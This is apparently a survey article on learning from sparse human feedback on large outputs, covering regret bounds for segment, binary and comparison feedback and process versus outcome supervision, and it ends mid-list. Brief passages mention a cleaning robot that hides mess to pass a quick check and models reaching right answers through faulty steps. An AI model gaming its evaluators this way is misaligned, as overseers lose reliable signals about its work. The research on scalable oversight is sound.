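# Learning from Sparse Human Feedback on Large Outputs: Regret Bounds and Experimental Design

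## The problem of supervising outputs too large to judge whole

Learning from sparse human feedback is the branch of machine learning that trains systems on a small number of human judgements. This becomes harder as the systems' outputs get larger. A person may not have time to read a book-length text, a large program or the record of everything a software agent did in a day, and may be unable to give it one sensible grade even after reading it. The same person can often judge a chapter, a function or a short stretch of actions. Researchers study whether a system can learn to produce good wholes from judgements of pieces alone, how many judgements it needs, and which pieces people should judge. In AI safety, the wider problem of supervising AI systems when it is impractical for people to carefully evaluate everything they do is called scalable oversight.

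Some of the clearest measurements of the shortage come from software development. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed one mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI tools to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a batch of proposed changes to a program, which a colleague normally reads before it is merged. The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the pool of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to about 21%. Automated reviewers filled much of the gap.

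The company merged about the same share of pull requests as before and later reversed no larger a share of them. He and colleagues treat this only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, because neither measure captures undiscovered defects. The evidence also comes from a single, unusually keen company. AI-written code does not seem to be quicker to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations by Zhong and colleagues, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code.

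After the goal took effect, the median AI-written pull request at the company changed 66 lines. A reviewer can read a change of that size, but the company ran short of reviewing time. The theory in the following sections starts from a harder case, in which a single output is too long for any reviewer to judge reliably.

### From a suggestion in 2016 to a formal model

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with a robot that cleans an office. Its designers care about how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. Nobody has time to do that for every training run, so the designers use a quicker check, such as whether any dirt is visible. A robot trained on that check can score well by hiding the mess.

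They suggested several ways to make the most of a limited number of careful evaluations. One was semi-supervised reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding what it does. In the semi-supervised version, the learner sees its reward on only a small fraction of steps or attempts, although its final score counts all of them. In the variant they found most interesting, the learner requests the rewards it would learn most from.

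Another suggestion was hierarchical reinforcement learning. A top-level agent takes a few abstract actions, each covering a long stretch of work, and delegates each to a sub-agent. The top-level agent does not have to learn the details, so it may learn from very sparse rewards. It gives the sub-agents synthetic rewards for completing their assigned pieces, so they get frequent rewards even when people provide few. Amodei and colleagues thought this "particularly promising" for oversight but proved nothing about it. They also noted in a footnote that sub-agents might act in ways that do not serve the top-level agent's real goal.

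In 2024 Yan and Lipton built a mathematical model around the idea and proved guarantees for it in *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*. In their model the rewards come from people judging the pieces, whereas in the 2016 sketch the agent above rewarded the sub-agents. They explicitly assume bounded feedback, meaning that a person can reliably judge only pieces below a fixed length.

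### An essay as the running example

Yan and Lipton illustrate their model with a long argumentative essay. Suppose, for example, that the essay makes 10 arguments of 20 sentences each, and that writing one sentence is one step. The whole essay then takes 200 steps.

Such a task is usually modelled as a Markov decision process. The *state* is the situation the writer faces, here the text written so far. The *action* is what the writer does next, here the next sentence. A *policy*, written π, is a rule that picks an action in each state, possibly at random. Following a policy from the blank page to the last sentence is one *episode*, and the resulting sequence of states and actions is a *trajectory*. The number of steps in an episode is the *horizon*, H, which is 200 here. Each step earns a *reward* r(s, a) that depends on the state s and the action a. Yan and Lipton let it range from 0 to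 1, so a perfect essay would earn 200. The reward stands for what a careful reader would think, and the learner has to infer it from people's judgements because no instrument measures it.

The *value* of a policy, V^π(s₁), is the average total reward of the essays it writes from the starting state s₁. The best policy has value V*(s₁).

Under bounded feedback with a limit of 20 steps, nobody can reliably grade the whole 200-step essay. But a person can grade the outline, which is a sequence of 10 choices, or any one written-out argument, which has 20 steps. How much this helps depends on how the essay is divided. Two arguments of 100 sentences each would still be too long to grade. For an essay of this length, the longest piece can shrink to about 14 steps, the square root of 200, before the outline becomes longer than the arguments. A later section on numerical ratings explains how a learner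 trains both levels at once.

A weakness of this way of counting is that the limit covers only the steps under judgement and ignores whatever else a reader must know to judge them. Suppose the ninth argument contradicts the second. The reward in the model can penalise the contradiction, because the state includes all the text so far. But a labeller who reads only the ninth argument will miss it, and one who also reads the first eight has read far more than 20 steps. The model assumes that the labeller judges correctly anyway. That assumption looks mild for self-contained pieces but is strong for a tightly connected argument.

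### Regret and sample complexity

A learner starts out writing poor essays and improves. *Regret* adds up what the poor ones cost. Let πₖ be the policy that the learner uses in episode k. After K episodes the regret, in the form that Jin, Bubeck and colleagues (2018), in *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?*, use, is

$$\text{Regret}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left[ V^{*}(s_1) - V^{\pi_k}(s_1) \right].$$

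Each term is the gap between the best policy's average score and the current policy's. A learner that loses 10 points on every essay has regret 10K. A learner is doing better if its regret is *sublinear*, meaning that it grows more slowly than K. Many guarantees in this field have regret growing as the square root of K. If the regret is 100√K, for instance, the figures are as follows.

| Essays written (K) | Total regret (100√K) | Average loss per essay |
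|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 0.1 |

The total loss keeps rising, but the average loss is 100√K/K = 100/√K, which tends to zero. With 100 times as much practice, the average loss falls to a tenth of its previous value.

The square root is also close to the best possible rate. Jin and colleagues prove that, in problems with finitely many states and actions, the worst-case regret of every algorithm grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of steps taken. This holds even if the learner sees its reward after each step, so a learner that gets feedback only on pieces can't beat the bound either.

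Not every sensible-looking method achieves sublinear regret. The same paper describes a task like a combination lock, in which the learner gets no reward until it has made the right choice at each of the first H/2 steps. A learner that starts from zero estimates and explores only by random choices finds the combination in a given episode with probability at most A^(−H/2), where A is the number of actions. With two actions and a horizon of 200, that probability is at most 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, so the learner would need roughly 10³⁰ episodes to find it. Jin and colleagues avoid this problem by adding a bonus to the estimated value of actions the learner has rarely tried.

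*Sample complexity* is the number of episodes a learner needs before it can output a policy whose value is within ε of the best. Unlike regret, it does not count losses during training. A regret bound implies a sample-complexity bound if the learner outputs a policy picked at random from those it used in training, because that policy's expected loss equals the average loss. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the general rule that regret of at most C·K^(1−α) yields a sample complexity of about (C/ε)^(1/α). With C = 100 and α = ½, reducing the expected loss to one point per essay takes about 10,000 essays, which agrees with the table.

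Converting a sample-complexity guarantee into a regret guarantee gives a weaker bound. Suppose a method needs about 1/ε² episodes to find a policy within ε of the best, and then stops exploring. If it explores for K^(2/3) of K episodes, it finds a policy that loses about K^(−1/3) per episode, so the remaining episodes add roughly K^(2/3) to the regret. Over a million episodes, this is 10,000, compared with 1,000 for a √K guarantee with the same constants. According to *Unifying PAC and Regret* (2017), K^(2/3) is the best regret rate that a sample-complexity guarantee of this kind implies.

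A learner with low regret can be slow to find the best policy. *Beyond No Regret* (2021) contains a family of problems in which any low-regret learner needs a number of episodes exponential in the number of states to find the best policy, while an algorithm designed for search needs only a polynomial number. Low regret requires the learner to spend most episodes on actions that already look good, and those may not be the informative ones.

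Regret is the natural measure when customers receive every essay the system writes while it learns, because they suffer its mistakes. If the trial essays are discarded, sample complexity is closer to what matters. Even then, episodes and human judgements need to be counted separately, because a team that rates all ten arguments in each of 10,000 essays makes 100,000 judgements.

### Ratings, approvals and comparisons

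People can give feedback in several forms, and the guarantees differ between them. *Cardinal feedback* is a numerical rating of a piece's quality. *Binary feedback* is approval or disapproval of a single piece. *Ordinal feedback* indicates which of two pieces is better, but not by how much.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) formalize the first two. They cut each trajectory into m equal *segments*, contiguous pieces that people judge separately. In the essay, m = 10 makes each argument a segment. In their cardinal version, *sum feedback*, the labeller reports the segment's total reward plus some random error. For an argument whose 20 sentences are worth 12 points in total, the labeller might report 12.4.

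For binary feedback they let rewards be negative as well as positive, and set the probability of a thumbs-up at σ(x), where x is the segment's total reward and

$$\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A total of 2 earns approval about 88% of the time, a total of 0 half the time, and a total of −1 about 27% of the time. The learner sees only the single bit each time and has to estimate the underlying reward from many of them.

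For comparisons the standard assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, under which the chance of preferring one item is a logistic function of the reward difference:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B).$$

If argument A is worth 2 and argument B is worth 1, labellers choose A about 73% of the time. If the difference is 3, they choose A about 95% of the time. Arguments worth 12 and 11 would also give about 73%, because the formula uses only the difference. An approval works mathematically like a comparison with an imaginary item worth zero, which gives it a fixed reference point that an ordinary comparison lacks.

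Comparisons are one of the main ways language models learn what people want (Xing 2026, *Attention Limited Reward Learning*), so what comparisons miss matters in practice. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no algorithm can systematically find the model people like best using only comparisons of responses.

### Rewards built from features

An essay has far too many possible states for a learner to estimate a separate reward for each one. With 50 candidate sentences at every step there would be 50²⁰⁰ complete texts. Both Yan and Lipton, in their analysis of comparisons, and Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, therefore assume a *linear reward*. Each state and action has a list of d known features φ(s, a), the reader's taste consists of d unknown weights θ*, and the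 reward is the sum of features times weights:

$$r(s,a) = \langle \phi(s,a), \theta^{*} \rangle.$$

Suppose each sentence has three features, each 0 or 1: whether it is relevant to the argument, cites evidence and is clear. Suppose also that the reader gives these features weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A sentence that is relevant and clear but cites no evidence scores 0.7. An argument with 14 relevant sentences, 6 that cite evidence and 10 that are clear scores 7 + 1.8 + 2 = 10.8.

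An argument's total score depends on the same three weights as a single sentence's score, so a rating of the total gives one noisy equation in three unknowns. Without the noise, three arguments with suitably different feature counts would be enough to solve for the weights, and the learner could then score sentences that no person has rated. Ten arguments with identical feature counts would only repeat one equation ten times, so how much the learner can work out depends on which arguments people are shown.

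Du and colleagues treat every state and action separately, which is the special case with one feature for each state-action pair. With a shorter list of features, the guarantees of Liu and colleagues depend on the number of features instead of the number of states and actions. However, somebody has to supply the right list. If the reader dislikes repetition and no feature measures it, no choice of weights will reproduce the reader's judgement, and the guarantees no longer apply.

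### Four kinds of scarcity

"Sparse feedback" can mean several things, and papers that use similar words often address different shortages.

One limit is that each reliable judgement covers only a short piece of the output. This is Yan and Lipton's bounded feedback. No labeller can give a useful grade for a whole essay, however much they are paid.

Information can also be scarce because one judgement summarises many steps. Even if a labeller accurately scores the essay at 120 points out of 200, we can't tell from the score whether the third argument was weak or every argument was mediocre. This problem motivates Liu and colleagues' work on segment feedback, a compromise between one signal per trajectory and one per step.

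Money and time also limit how many judgements people can collect. Amodei and colleagues' semi-supervised learner has to work with few of them. As a simple first experiment, they proposed revealing the reward on a random 10% of episodes and checking whether the system learns almost as fast as it would with all the rewards. When labels are few, the obvious remedy is to choose carefully what to label.

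The remaining shortage is of labellers' attention. A labeller may notice only that one answer is more fluent and choose it. In Xing's model, the number of comparisons needed to identify the better of two items grows as 1/(β²δ²), where δ is the size of the reward gap and β measures attention, so halving the attention quadruples the number needed.

A result about one of these shortages may be useless for another, or even misleading. Du and colleagues find that under sum feedback, cutting the trajectory into more segments hardly reduces regret. This does not show that splitting an essay into its arguments is pointless, because their model assumes that the labeller can total up 200 steps with no error beyond the random noise of the steps themselves. Yan and Lipton's result is compatible with this one because they assume a labeller who cannot do that, and who can give feedback only if the output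 is split.

Remedies can also work against each other. Splitting the essay avoids the length limit, but it strains the budget by replacing one judgement with as many as eleven, ten for the arguments and one for the outline. Buying more labels eases the budget but doesn't help with an essay that nobody can grade. Xing argues that choosing questions cleverly cannot substitute for attention, because it leaves the amount of attention unchanged.

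The software company from the start of this section shows how hard it can be to tell the shortages apart from outside. By the end of the period, about a third of its pull requests had no human review at all, which is a shortage of judgements. The median reviewer kept writing about three reviews with comments a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers may have given some of those approvals after a hurried glance and others after reading carefully and finding nothing to add, and a count of approvals does not separate the two.

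## How the length of the judged piece affects learning

When people can judge an output only in pieces, shorter pieces mean more judgements per output. Du and colleagues found that using shorter pieces speeds up learning enormously when the labeller gives each piece a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but hardly at all when the labeller gives each piece a numerical total.

The model divides a trajectory of H steps into m segments of equal length, and the learner receives one judgement for each segment. The learner also receives the full record of states and actions, but the judgements don't identify which steps earned the reward. Setting m = 1 gives one judgement for the whole trajectory. With numerical ratings, m = H gives a rating at every step, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

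The labellers judge every segment, making K × m judgements over K episodes. This feedback is coarse, but it covers every step the learner took, so the results below concern only how finely to cut an output, not which pieces to leave unjudged when there are too few labels.

### One judgement for the whole output

Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, analysed the case m = 1 with numerical ratings, where the learner gets one number per episode, the noisy sum of the rewards along the trajectory. They point out that scoring every action of a self-driving car would be very expensive, and that a person asked to do it might refuse.

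Each total gives one noisy equation in the unknown rewards, just as each rating of an argument gave one noisy equation in the reader's weights. The coefficients for trajectory τ, listed in φ^τ, are the number of times it visited each state-action pair. After enough varied trajectories, the learner can estimate the rewards by least squares.

To get that variety, Efroni and colleagues use an algorithm that favours policies whose value is still uncertain. If the learner already knows the transitions (how actions change the state), its regret is about SAH√K, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. Choosing the policy in each episode is computationally intractable, so they also give a tractable version that plans with randomly perturbed reward estimates. Its regret bound is larger, at (SA)^(3/2)·H√K.

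They also considered the simpler approach of adjusting the policy directly in whichever direction raises the total score. This also needs only the total, but the number of episodes required can grow exponentially with H when good behaviour is hard to find by chance. Liu and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Zhuo and colleagues that a learner who sees only the total, without the record of states and actions, cannot avoid exponential dependence on H in the worst case.

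Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021) replaced the number with a single bit, "good" or "bad", at the end of each episode, and proved that a learner can still achieve sublinear regret (*On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*). Their learner tries to maximise the chance of approval, whereas Du and colleagues' learner uses the approvals to infer the rewards and then maximises the expected total.

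Maximizing the average worth of essays can conflict with maximizing approval. Suppose one policy always writes essays worth 2, and another writes essays worth 10 half the time and −2 the other half. The erratic policy has the higher average, 4 against 2, but labellers approve of its essays only 56% of the time, compared with 88% for the steady policy. A learner that seeks approval may also need to track how well the essay has gone so far, because a writer whose essay is already going very well should avoid risks. This tracking makes planning harder. According to Du and colleagues, the algorithms of Chatterji and colleagues are either computationally inefficient or have regret that grows as K^(2/3).

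### Thumbs-up and thumbs-down

For binary feedback, Du and colleagues propose an algorithm called SegBiTS. It repeats four steps in every episode:

1. *Estimate.* It finds the rewards that make all the past thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs most probable, with a small penalty on extreme values.
2. *Sample.* It adds random noise to the estimate. The noise is large for combinations of rewards that past segments have measured poorly and small for those they have measured well. The algorithm keeps track of this with an information matrix, which sums φφ^⊤ over all past segments.
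3. *Plan.* It computes the policy that would be best if the noisy estimate were correct.
4. *Observe.* It follows that policy for one episode and collects m new judgements.

The noise makes the learner explore. If the reward for some kind of sentence is uncertain, the noisy estimate will sometimes be high, so the learner will write such sentences and get feedback on them. The planning step can be solved with standard methods, so the algorithm is computationally efficient.

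With rewards between −r_max and r_max and known transitions, the regret of SegBiTS is at most about

$$\exp\left(\frac{H r_{\max}}{2m}\right) \cdot C \cdot \sqrt{K},$$

where C collects factors that grow only polynomially with the numbers of states, actions and steps, along with logarithms. Du and colleagues also prove that every algorithm, on some problems and for large enough K, has regret of at least about

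$$\exp\left(\left(\tfrac{1}{2}-c_0\right)\frac{H r_{\max}}{m}\right)\sqrt{SAmK},$$

where c₀ can be any small positive number. The exponential parts of the two bounds nearly match, so no cleverer algorithm can remove the exponential. The rest is far apart. The upper bound grows with the cube of the number of state-action pairs and the lower bound with its square root. Du and colleagues did not try to tighten these factors. When the learner must also discover the transitions, the upper bound keeps its exponential factor and gains a further polynomial term.

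The exponential comes from the shape of the logistic function, which is steep around zero and almost flat at both ends. Suppose each sentence of the essay is worth between −0.05 and 0.05, so that H·r_max = 10. A perfect essay, worth 10, gets a thumbs-up 99.995% of the time, and an essay worth 9 gets one 99.988% of the time. Detecting that difference would take on the order of 10,000 essays. If labellers judge the ten arguments separately, an argument worth 1 gets a thumbs-up 73.1% of the time and one worth 0.9 gets one 71.1% of the time. Detecting this difference takes about 500 judgements, or 50 essays at ten judgements per essay.

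With binary feedback on whole essays, the learner could still quickly tell terrible essays from excellent ones, because an essay worth −9 would almost always get a thumbs-down. But the learner would struggle to tell good essays from slightly better ones.

A rough calculation links the loss of information to regret. Suppose two policies differ by δ in total reward, spread evenly over m segments, so each segment differs by δ/m. One judgement gives information of roughly the slope of the logistic function times (δ/m)². Each episode has m judgements, so K episodes give about K × slope × δ²/m in total. The learner can't tell the policies apart until this total reaches about 1, so it can miss gaps of up to δ ≈ √(m/(K × slope)). If it loses δ in every episode, its regret is Kδ ≈ √(Km/slope). When a segment's total reward is H·r_max/m, the slope is about exp(−H·r_max/m), so the regret is about exp(H·r_max/(2m))·√(Km).

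This agrees with the lower bound, except for the number of states and actions. It also shows m outside the exponential, in the factor √m. The figures below are for the essay with H·r_max = 10.

| Segments (m) | Sentences per segment | exp(H·r_max/2m) | The same, times √m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 148 | 148 |
| 2 | 100 | 12 | 17 |
| 5 | 40 | 2.7 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 20 | 1.6 | 5.2 |
| 20 | 10 | 1.3 | 5.7 |
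| 200 | 1 | 1.03 | 14.5 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few cuts. If regret followed the last column, the best choice would be m = H·r_max, where a segment's total is at most 1. With further cuts, each judgement would be so close to a coin toss that the extra judgements would not make up for the lost information. The upper bound for SegBiTS also depends on m in other ways, so its best m may be different.

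The table counts episodes, but a team that pays per judgement should divide each essay into fewer segments. A fixed number of judgements covers a tenth as many essays at ten segments per essay as at one. By the same rough formula, the average loss is then proportional to m·exp(H·r_max/2m), which is smallest at m = 5.

These results assume that the labeller compares a piece's total reward with a fixed standard of zero. In the hard problems used to prove the lower bound, every segment is close to the best possible, so nearly every piece gets a thumbs-up. A labeller who approved only essays that were better than usual would be back on the steep part of the curve. So might one who judged the average quality of the sentences, because an average does not grow with length. The exponential penalty is therefore a serious concern for one-bit labels when nearly all of them are positive, but much less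 of a concern for long pieces in general.

### Numerical ratings

Under sum feedback, the same calculation gives a regret that does not depend on the number of segments, m. Du and colleagues assume that each step adds independent noise, so the variance of a segment's rating is proportional to the segment's length, H/m. Each rating then provides information of about (δ/m)² divided by H/m, and the m ratings together provide about δ²/H. The learner therefore cannot detect gaps of about √(H/K), and its regret is about √(HK).

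Suppose the noise on each sentence of the essay has a standard deviation of 1. A rating of the whole essay has noise of √200, about 14 points. Each of ten argument ratings has noise of √20, about 4.5 points, but their sum again has noise of about 14 points. The separate ratings show which argument was good, which can help in particular cases but does not improve the worst-case growth with H and K.

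For known transitions, the upper bound is SA√(HK) up to a logarithmic factor, plus terms that grow at most logarithmically with K. The lower bound is √(SAHK). Neither bound depends polynomially on m, but they differ by a factor of √(SA), which is about 32 with 100 states and 10 actions. These bounds alone therefore do not rule out a sizeable gain from finer segments.

An algorithm called E-LinUCB achieves the upper bound. It first explores for a fixed number of episodes, using a mixture of policies chosen to measure even the hardest-to-measure combination of rewards as well as possible, a criterion that statisticians call E-optimal design. After that, it estimates the rewards by least squares and, in each later episode, picks the policy with the highest estimated value plus a bonus for uncertainty. The initial exploration keeps the later bonuses small, so E-LinUCB's regret is lower than that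 of Efroni and colleagues' comparable algorithm by a factor of √H, about 14 for the 200-step essay. E-LinUCB is also computationally inefficient, and Du and colleagues designed it mainly to find out how regret depends on m.

Whether m cancels depends on how the labeller's errors grow with length. If the standard deviation of a rating grew in proportion to the length of the piece, as it might for a reader who loses track, the same calculation would show regret falling as 1/√m, so using ten segments instead of one would reduce it by about two thirds. If every rating had the same error whatever the piece's length, for instance because labellers round to the nearest whole mark, regret would rise as √m. Du and colleagues justify using segments partly by saying that people find them easier to evaluate than whole trajectories, but their noise model does not include this advantage.

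A score on a short scale, such as one to five stars, is finer than a thumbs-up but coarser than a number. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025) covers a learner that gets one such score per episode and tries to maximise the average score. The reward can depend on the whole trajectory through a known list of features, so it need not be a sum over steps. In the essay, one feature could record whether two arguments contradict each other. With known transitions, the regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of episodes, but the bound contains a factor exponential in the maximum allowed size of the feature weights. Even with more levels, if an essay is almost certain to get five stars, the learner learns as little from the score as from an almost certain thumbs-up.

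### What the experiments test

Du and colleagues tested the binary algorithms in an artificial environment with nine states: a neutral starting state, four good states worth 0.5 and four bad states worth −0.5. In each state, one of five actions led to a good state with probability 0.9, while the others did so with probability 0.1. Each episode lasted 100 steps. For each of nine values of m from 1 to 100, they averaged 20 runs of 30,000 episodes.

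Regret fell rapidly as m rose, whether or not the learner knew the transitions in advance. The exponential factor in this environment is about 3.5 at m = 20 and about 70 billion at m = 1. Measured regret could not grow that much, because even a policy that always chooses wrongly loses only about 79 points per episode. The experiment therefore confirms that regret falls as m rises, but it can't show whether the effect is exponentially large when segments are very long.

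For sum feedback, Du and colleagues used three states, five actions and only 1,000 episodes because the algorithms were slow. Regret stayed almost the same for small m and decreased slightly for large m, in line with the logarithmic term in the bound. The E-LinUCB result calls for some caution because the algorithm's published settings require at least 1,500 exploratory episodes (100 for each of the 15 state-action pairs), more than the experiment ran. Either they shortened the exploration or the algorithm never finished it. If it never finished, the flat curve is little evidence about learning.

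### Larger problems and unequal pieces

Both sets of bounds from Du and colleagues grow with the number of states. Those from Liu and colleagues grow instead with the number of features, d, and both the transitions and the rewards depend on those features. For sum feedback with known transitions, Liu and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds that both equal d√(HK) up to logarithmic factors. This closes the gap left by the earlier bounds, so in the worst case for a given d, finer segments help by at most a logarithmic factor. For binary feedback, they prove a lower bound of exp(H·r_max/2m)·d√(Km). This bound doesn't have the small slack c₀ of the earlier result, but it holds only when r_max is at least ½.

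They also give computationally efficient algorithms for the case where the learner has to discover the transitions. This is difficult because the feedback covers whole segments, while planning proceeds step by step. Their method draws several noisy guesses of the rewards, plans separately for each with a bonus for uncertain transitions, and follows the plan with the highest predicted value. The exponential factor remains for binary feedback, and the bound for sum feedback still does not depend explicitly on m.

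In the binary experiments, with 30 states, 24 steps per episode and r_max = 0.1, regret fell substantially as m rose from 1 to 24. The exponential factor falls only from about 3.3 to 1.05 over that range, so it can explain at most a threefold improvement. The noise that the algorithm adds to its estimates also depends on segment length and may account for some of the rest.

Liu and colleagues then allowed the learner to look at each finished trajectory and choose where to cut it before the labeller responds. For any fixed number of segments, equal lengths minimise the dominant term in their regret bound for binary feedback, so cutting at natural boundaries instead of fixed intervals cannot reduce that term. The bound depends on the square root of a sum over segments. Each segment's contribution to the sum grows exponentially with its length, so one long segment can outweigh all the others.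 If the essay with r_max = 0.05 is cut into four pieces of 50 sentences, the sum is about 57. If it is cut into one piece of 140 sentences and three of 20, the sum is about 1,114, which makes the square root about 4.4 times as large.

Liu and colleagues say that this preference for equal segments may come from the limits of their analysis, and they have no lower bound for unequal ones. Their explanation is plausible because their algorithm estimates how informative a segment will be from its length alone, as if every step might earn the maximum reward. A long stretch of routine sentences, each earning almost no reward, would have a total near zero, where the logistic function is steep. It could therefore be left as one segment without making the labeller's response predictable.

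In Liu and colleagues' experiment, equal cuts gave the lowest regret with both four and six segments per episode, and regret generally rose as the cuts became more uneven. But the cuts were the same in every episode, the reward depended only on the action, and every state offered the same choices. No part of a trajectory was naturally different from any other, so a learner could not have gained by choosing its cuts by content. The experiment therefore could not settle whether choosing cuts this way can lower regret.

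## Judging the final result compared with judging each step

For numerical totals, cutting an output into finer segments brings little worst-case benefit, as Liu and colleagues showed. Research on reasoning systems has its own names for the two ends of that scale. *Outcome supervision* gives the learner one judgement of the finished result, such as whether a program passes its tests. *Process supervision*, or step supervision, gives it a judgement of every intermediate step. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the two kinds of reward as

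$$R_{\text{out}} = \mathbf{1}\{\text{final answer correct}\}, \qquad R_{\text{proc}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t,$$

where r_t scores step t given the problem and everything written so far. Outcome rewards are cheap wherever a program can check the answer, but they don't show which step caused a failure. Step labels do, at a much higher price, because somebody has to assess every line.

Early experiments suggested that step labels were worth the money. Theorems from 2025 and 2026 show when a learner needs them, which depends largely on whether the value of an output is a sum over its steps.

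### The mathematics experiments

Uesato and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback*, trained language models on grade-school math problems using labels for either the final answer or each step. Both kinds of label led to similar rates of wrong final answers, and labeling only the final answer took less human work. But to stop the models from reaching right answers through faulty steps, Uesato and colleagues needed either step labels or a trained reward model that imitated them.

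Lightman and colleagues (2023) used harder competition problems in *Let's Verify Step by Step* and collected about 800,000 human labels on individual steps. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to pick the best of many candidate solutions to each problem. Its pick had the right answer for 78% of test problems, compared with 72% for a reward model trained on final answers.

They also chose which solutions to label. The reward model learns little from obviously wrong solutions, so they favoured solutions that the current model scored highly despite a wrong final answer. Each of these contains at least one mistake that the model missed. In smaller experiments, with a large reward model in place of the human labellers, they estimated that this selection was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling randomly chosen solutions.

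*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, cites both papers for the claim that step-level supervision substantially outperforms outcome-level supervision. The claim matches Lightman and colleagues' results but is too strong for those of Uesato and colleagues, who found little difference in final-answer accuracy.

### When a total is as good as its parts

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, argue that any performance gap between process and outcome supervision probably comes from the learning algorithm rather than the labels. They study the *offline* setting, in which the learner receives a fixed set of trajectories that some earlier policy produced and cannot collect more. Process supervision gives the reward for every step of a trajectory, while outcome supervision gives only the total, R = r₁ + … + r_H. This total carries more information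 than a pass or fail.

Like Efroni and colleagues, they use least squares to find the step rewards that best fit the totals, here from a fixed set of candidate reward functions. They then use these estimates in place of the missing step rewards and run any standard offline algorithm on the data.

The guarantee requires *coverage*, the condition that the data measure every direction needed to evaluate the policies of interest. Jia and colleagues express it as a ratio. For each state and action, they divide how often the new policy π would visit it by how often the data-collecting policy did, and take the largest value:

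$$C_{\text{sa}} = \max_{h,s,a} \frac{d^{\pi}_h(s,a)}{d^{\text{off}}_h(s,a)}.$$

If the new policy would be in a given situation 30% of the time, and that situation makes up 10% of the data, the ratio for that situation is 3.

The same ratio for whole trajectories may be exponentially larger. Suppose a task has 10 steps with two options each, the state records only the step number, and the data-collecting policy flipped a coin at every step. A new policy that always makes the same ten choices makes each choice twice as often as the data-collecting policy did, so C_sa is 2. But its one trajectory makes up 1/1,024 of the data on average, so the trajectory ratio is 1,024.

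Jia and colleagues prove that the smaller ratio is enough. If totals lie between 0 and 1, then with n trajectories the error in the estimated value of any policy is at most about

$$H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{sa}} \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where |𝓡| is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the chance that the bound fails. A learner with step labels also needs an amount of data proportional to C_sa in the worst case. So when coverage holds, step labels reduce the number of trajectories by at most a power of the horizon.

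This is surprising because errors on individual steps can cancel in the total. An estimate might overrate one step and underrate another by the same amount, fit every total perfectly, and still be wrong for a policy that uses only the first step. The proof shows that these errors cannot do much harm when different trajectories pass through the same states.

For example, suppose an essay can begin with opening A or B and finish with ending X or Y, and that both openings leave the writer in the same state. The data contain exact total scores for AX, AY and BX. If the estimated score for A is one point too high, the estimates for X and Y must each be one point too low to match the totals for AX and AY. The estimate for B must then be one point too high to match the total for BX. These errors also cancel in BY, so its estimated total is correct even though nobody has rated that essay and the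 estimates for its parts are wrong.

The general proof relies on the Markov property, which means that what follows a state does not depend on how the writer reached it. If the errors on the paths into a state varied widely, the errors in the totals would vary too, whatever came afterwards. Small errors in the totals therefore mean that the error up to each commonly visited state is nearly constant. States where this fails are rare in the data, and the new policy visits them at most C_sa times as often as the data does. The proof therefore applies the ratio of visit frequencies once per state, instead of multiplying ratios from step to step.

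In the running essay example, however, the state contains all the text so far, so two different essays never lead to the same state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this for language models that write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, where C_sa essentially becomes the trajectory ratio. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to write each of 200 sentences, the ratio is 2²⁰⁰ and the guarantee is too weak to be useful. Assumptions about the reward can help. For example, if the reward depends on three known features, the data have to determine only three weights.

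### Learners that collect their own data

A learner that explores has no fixed dataset to check for coverage. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) instead uses *coverability*, C_cov, which is the smallest coverage ratio that a single distribution over states and actions can achieve for every policy the learner might consider. The paper's algorithm uses only total rewards and finds a policy within ε of the best after about C_cov·d·H³/ε² episodes, where d measures the richness of the candidate reward and value functions. This is within a factor of about H of the number of episodes needed by a comparable algorithm that uses step rewards.

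The algorithm has to estimate rewards and plan at the same time. Chen and colleagues show how the simpler approach of fitting the rewards first and then exploring as if they were correct can get stuck. In their example, the first step has a fixed reward and the second offers two actions.

| | First step | Second step, action 1 | Second step, action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
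| Wrong candidate | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

In both rows, the predicted total for action 2 is 0.39, so a learner that has tried only action 2 cannot tell the two candidates apart. If it settles on the wrong one, it will prefer action 2 and never observe the total that would correct the mistake.

Coverability can be enormous even when the rewards follow a simple formula. A learner with step rewards can often exploit the formula instead. Chen and colleagues prove that a learner with totals sometimes cannot, using a two-step problem:

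1. *The secret.* The environment hides a vector v, one of N known vectors of length 1 in d dimensions. N grows exponentially with d. The inner product ⟨a, v⟩, which measures how similar two vectors are, is 1 if a = v and at most b otherwise, for some b below 1.
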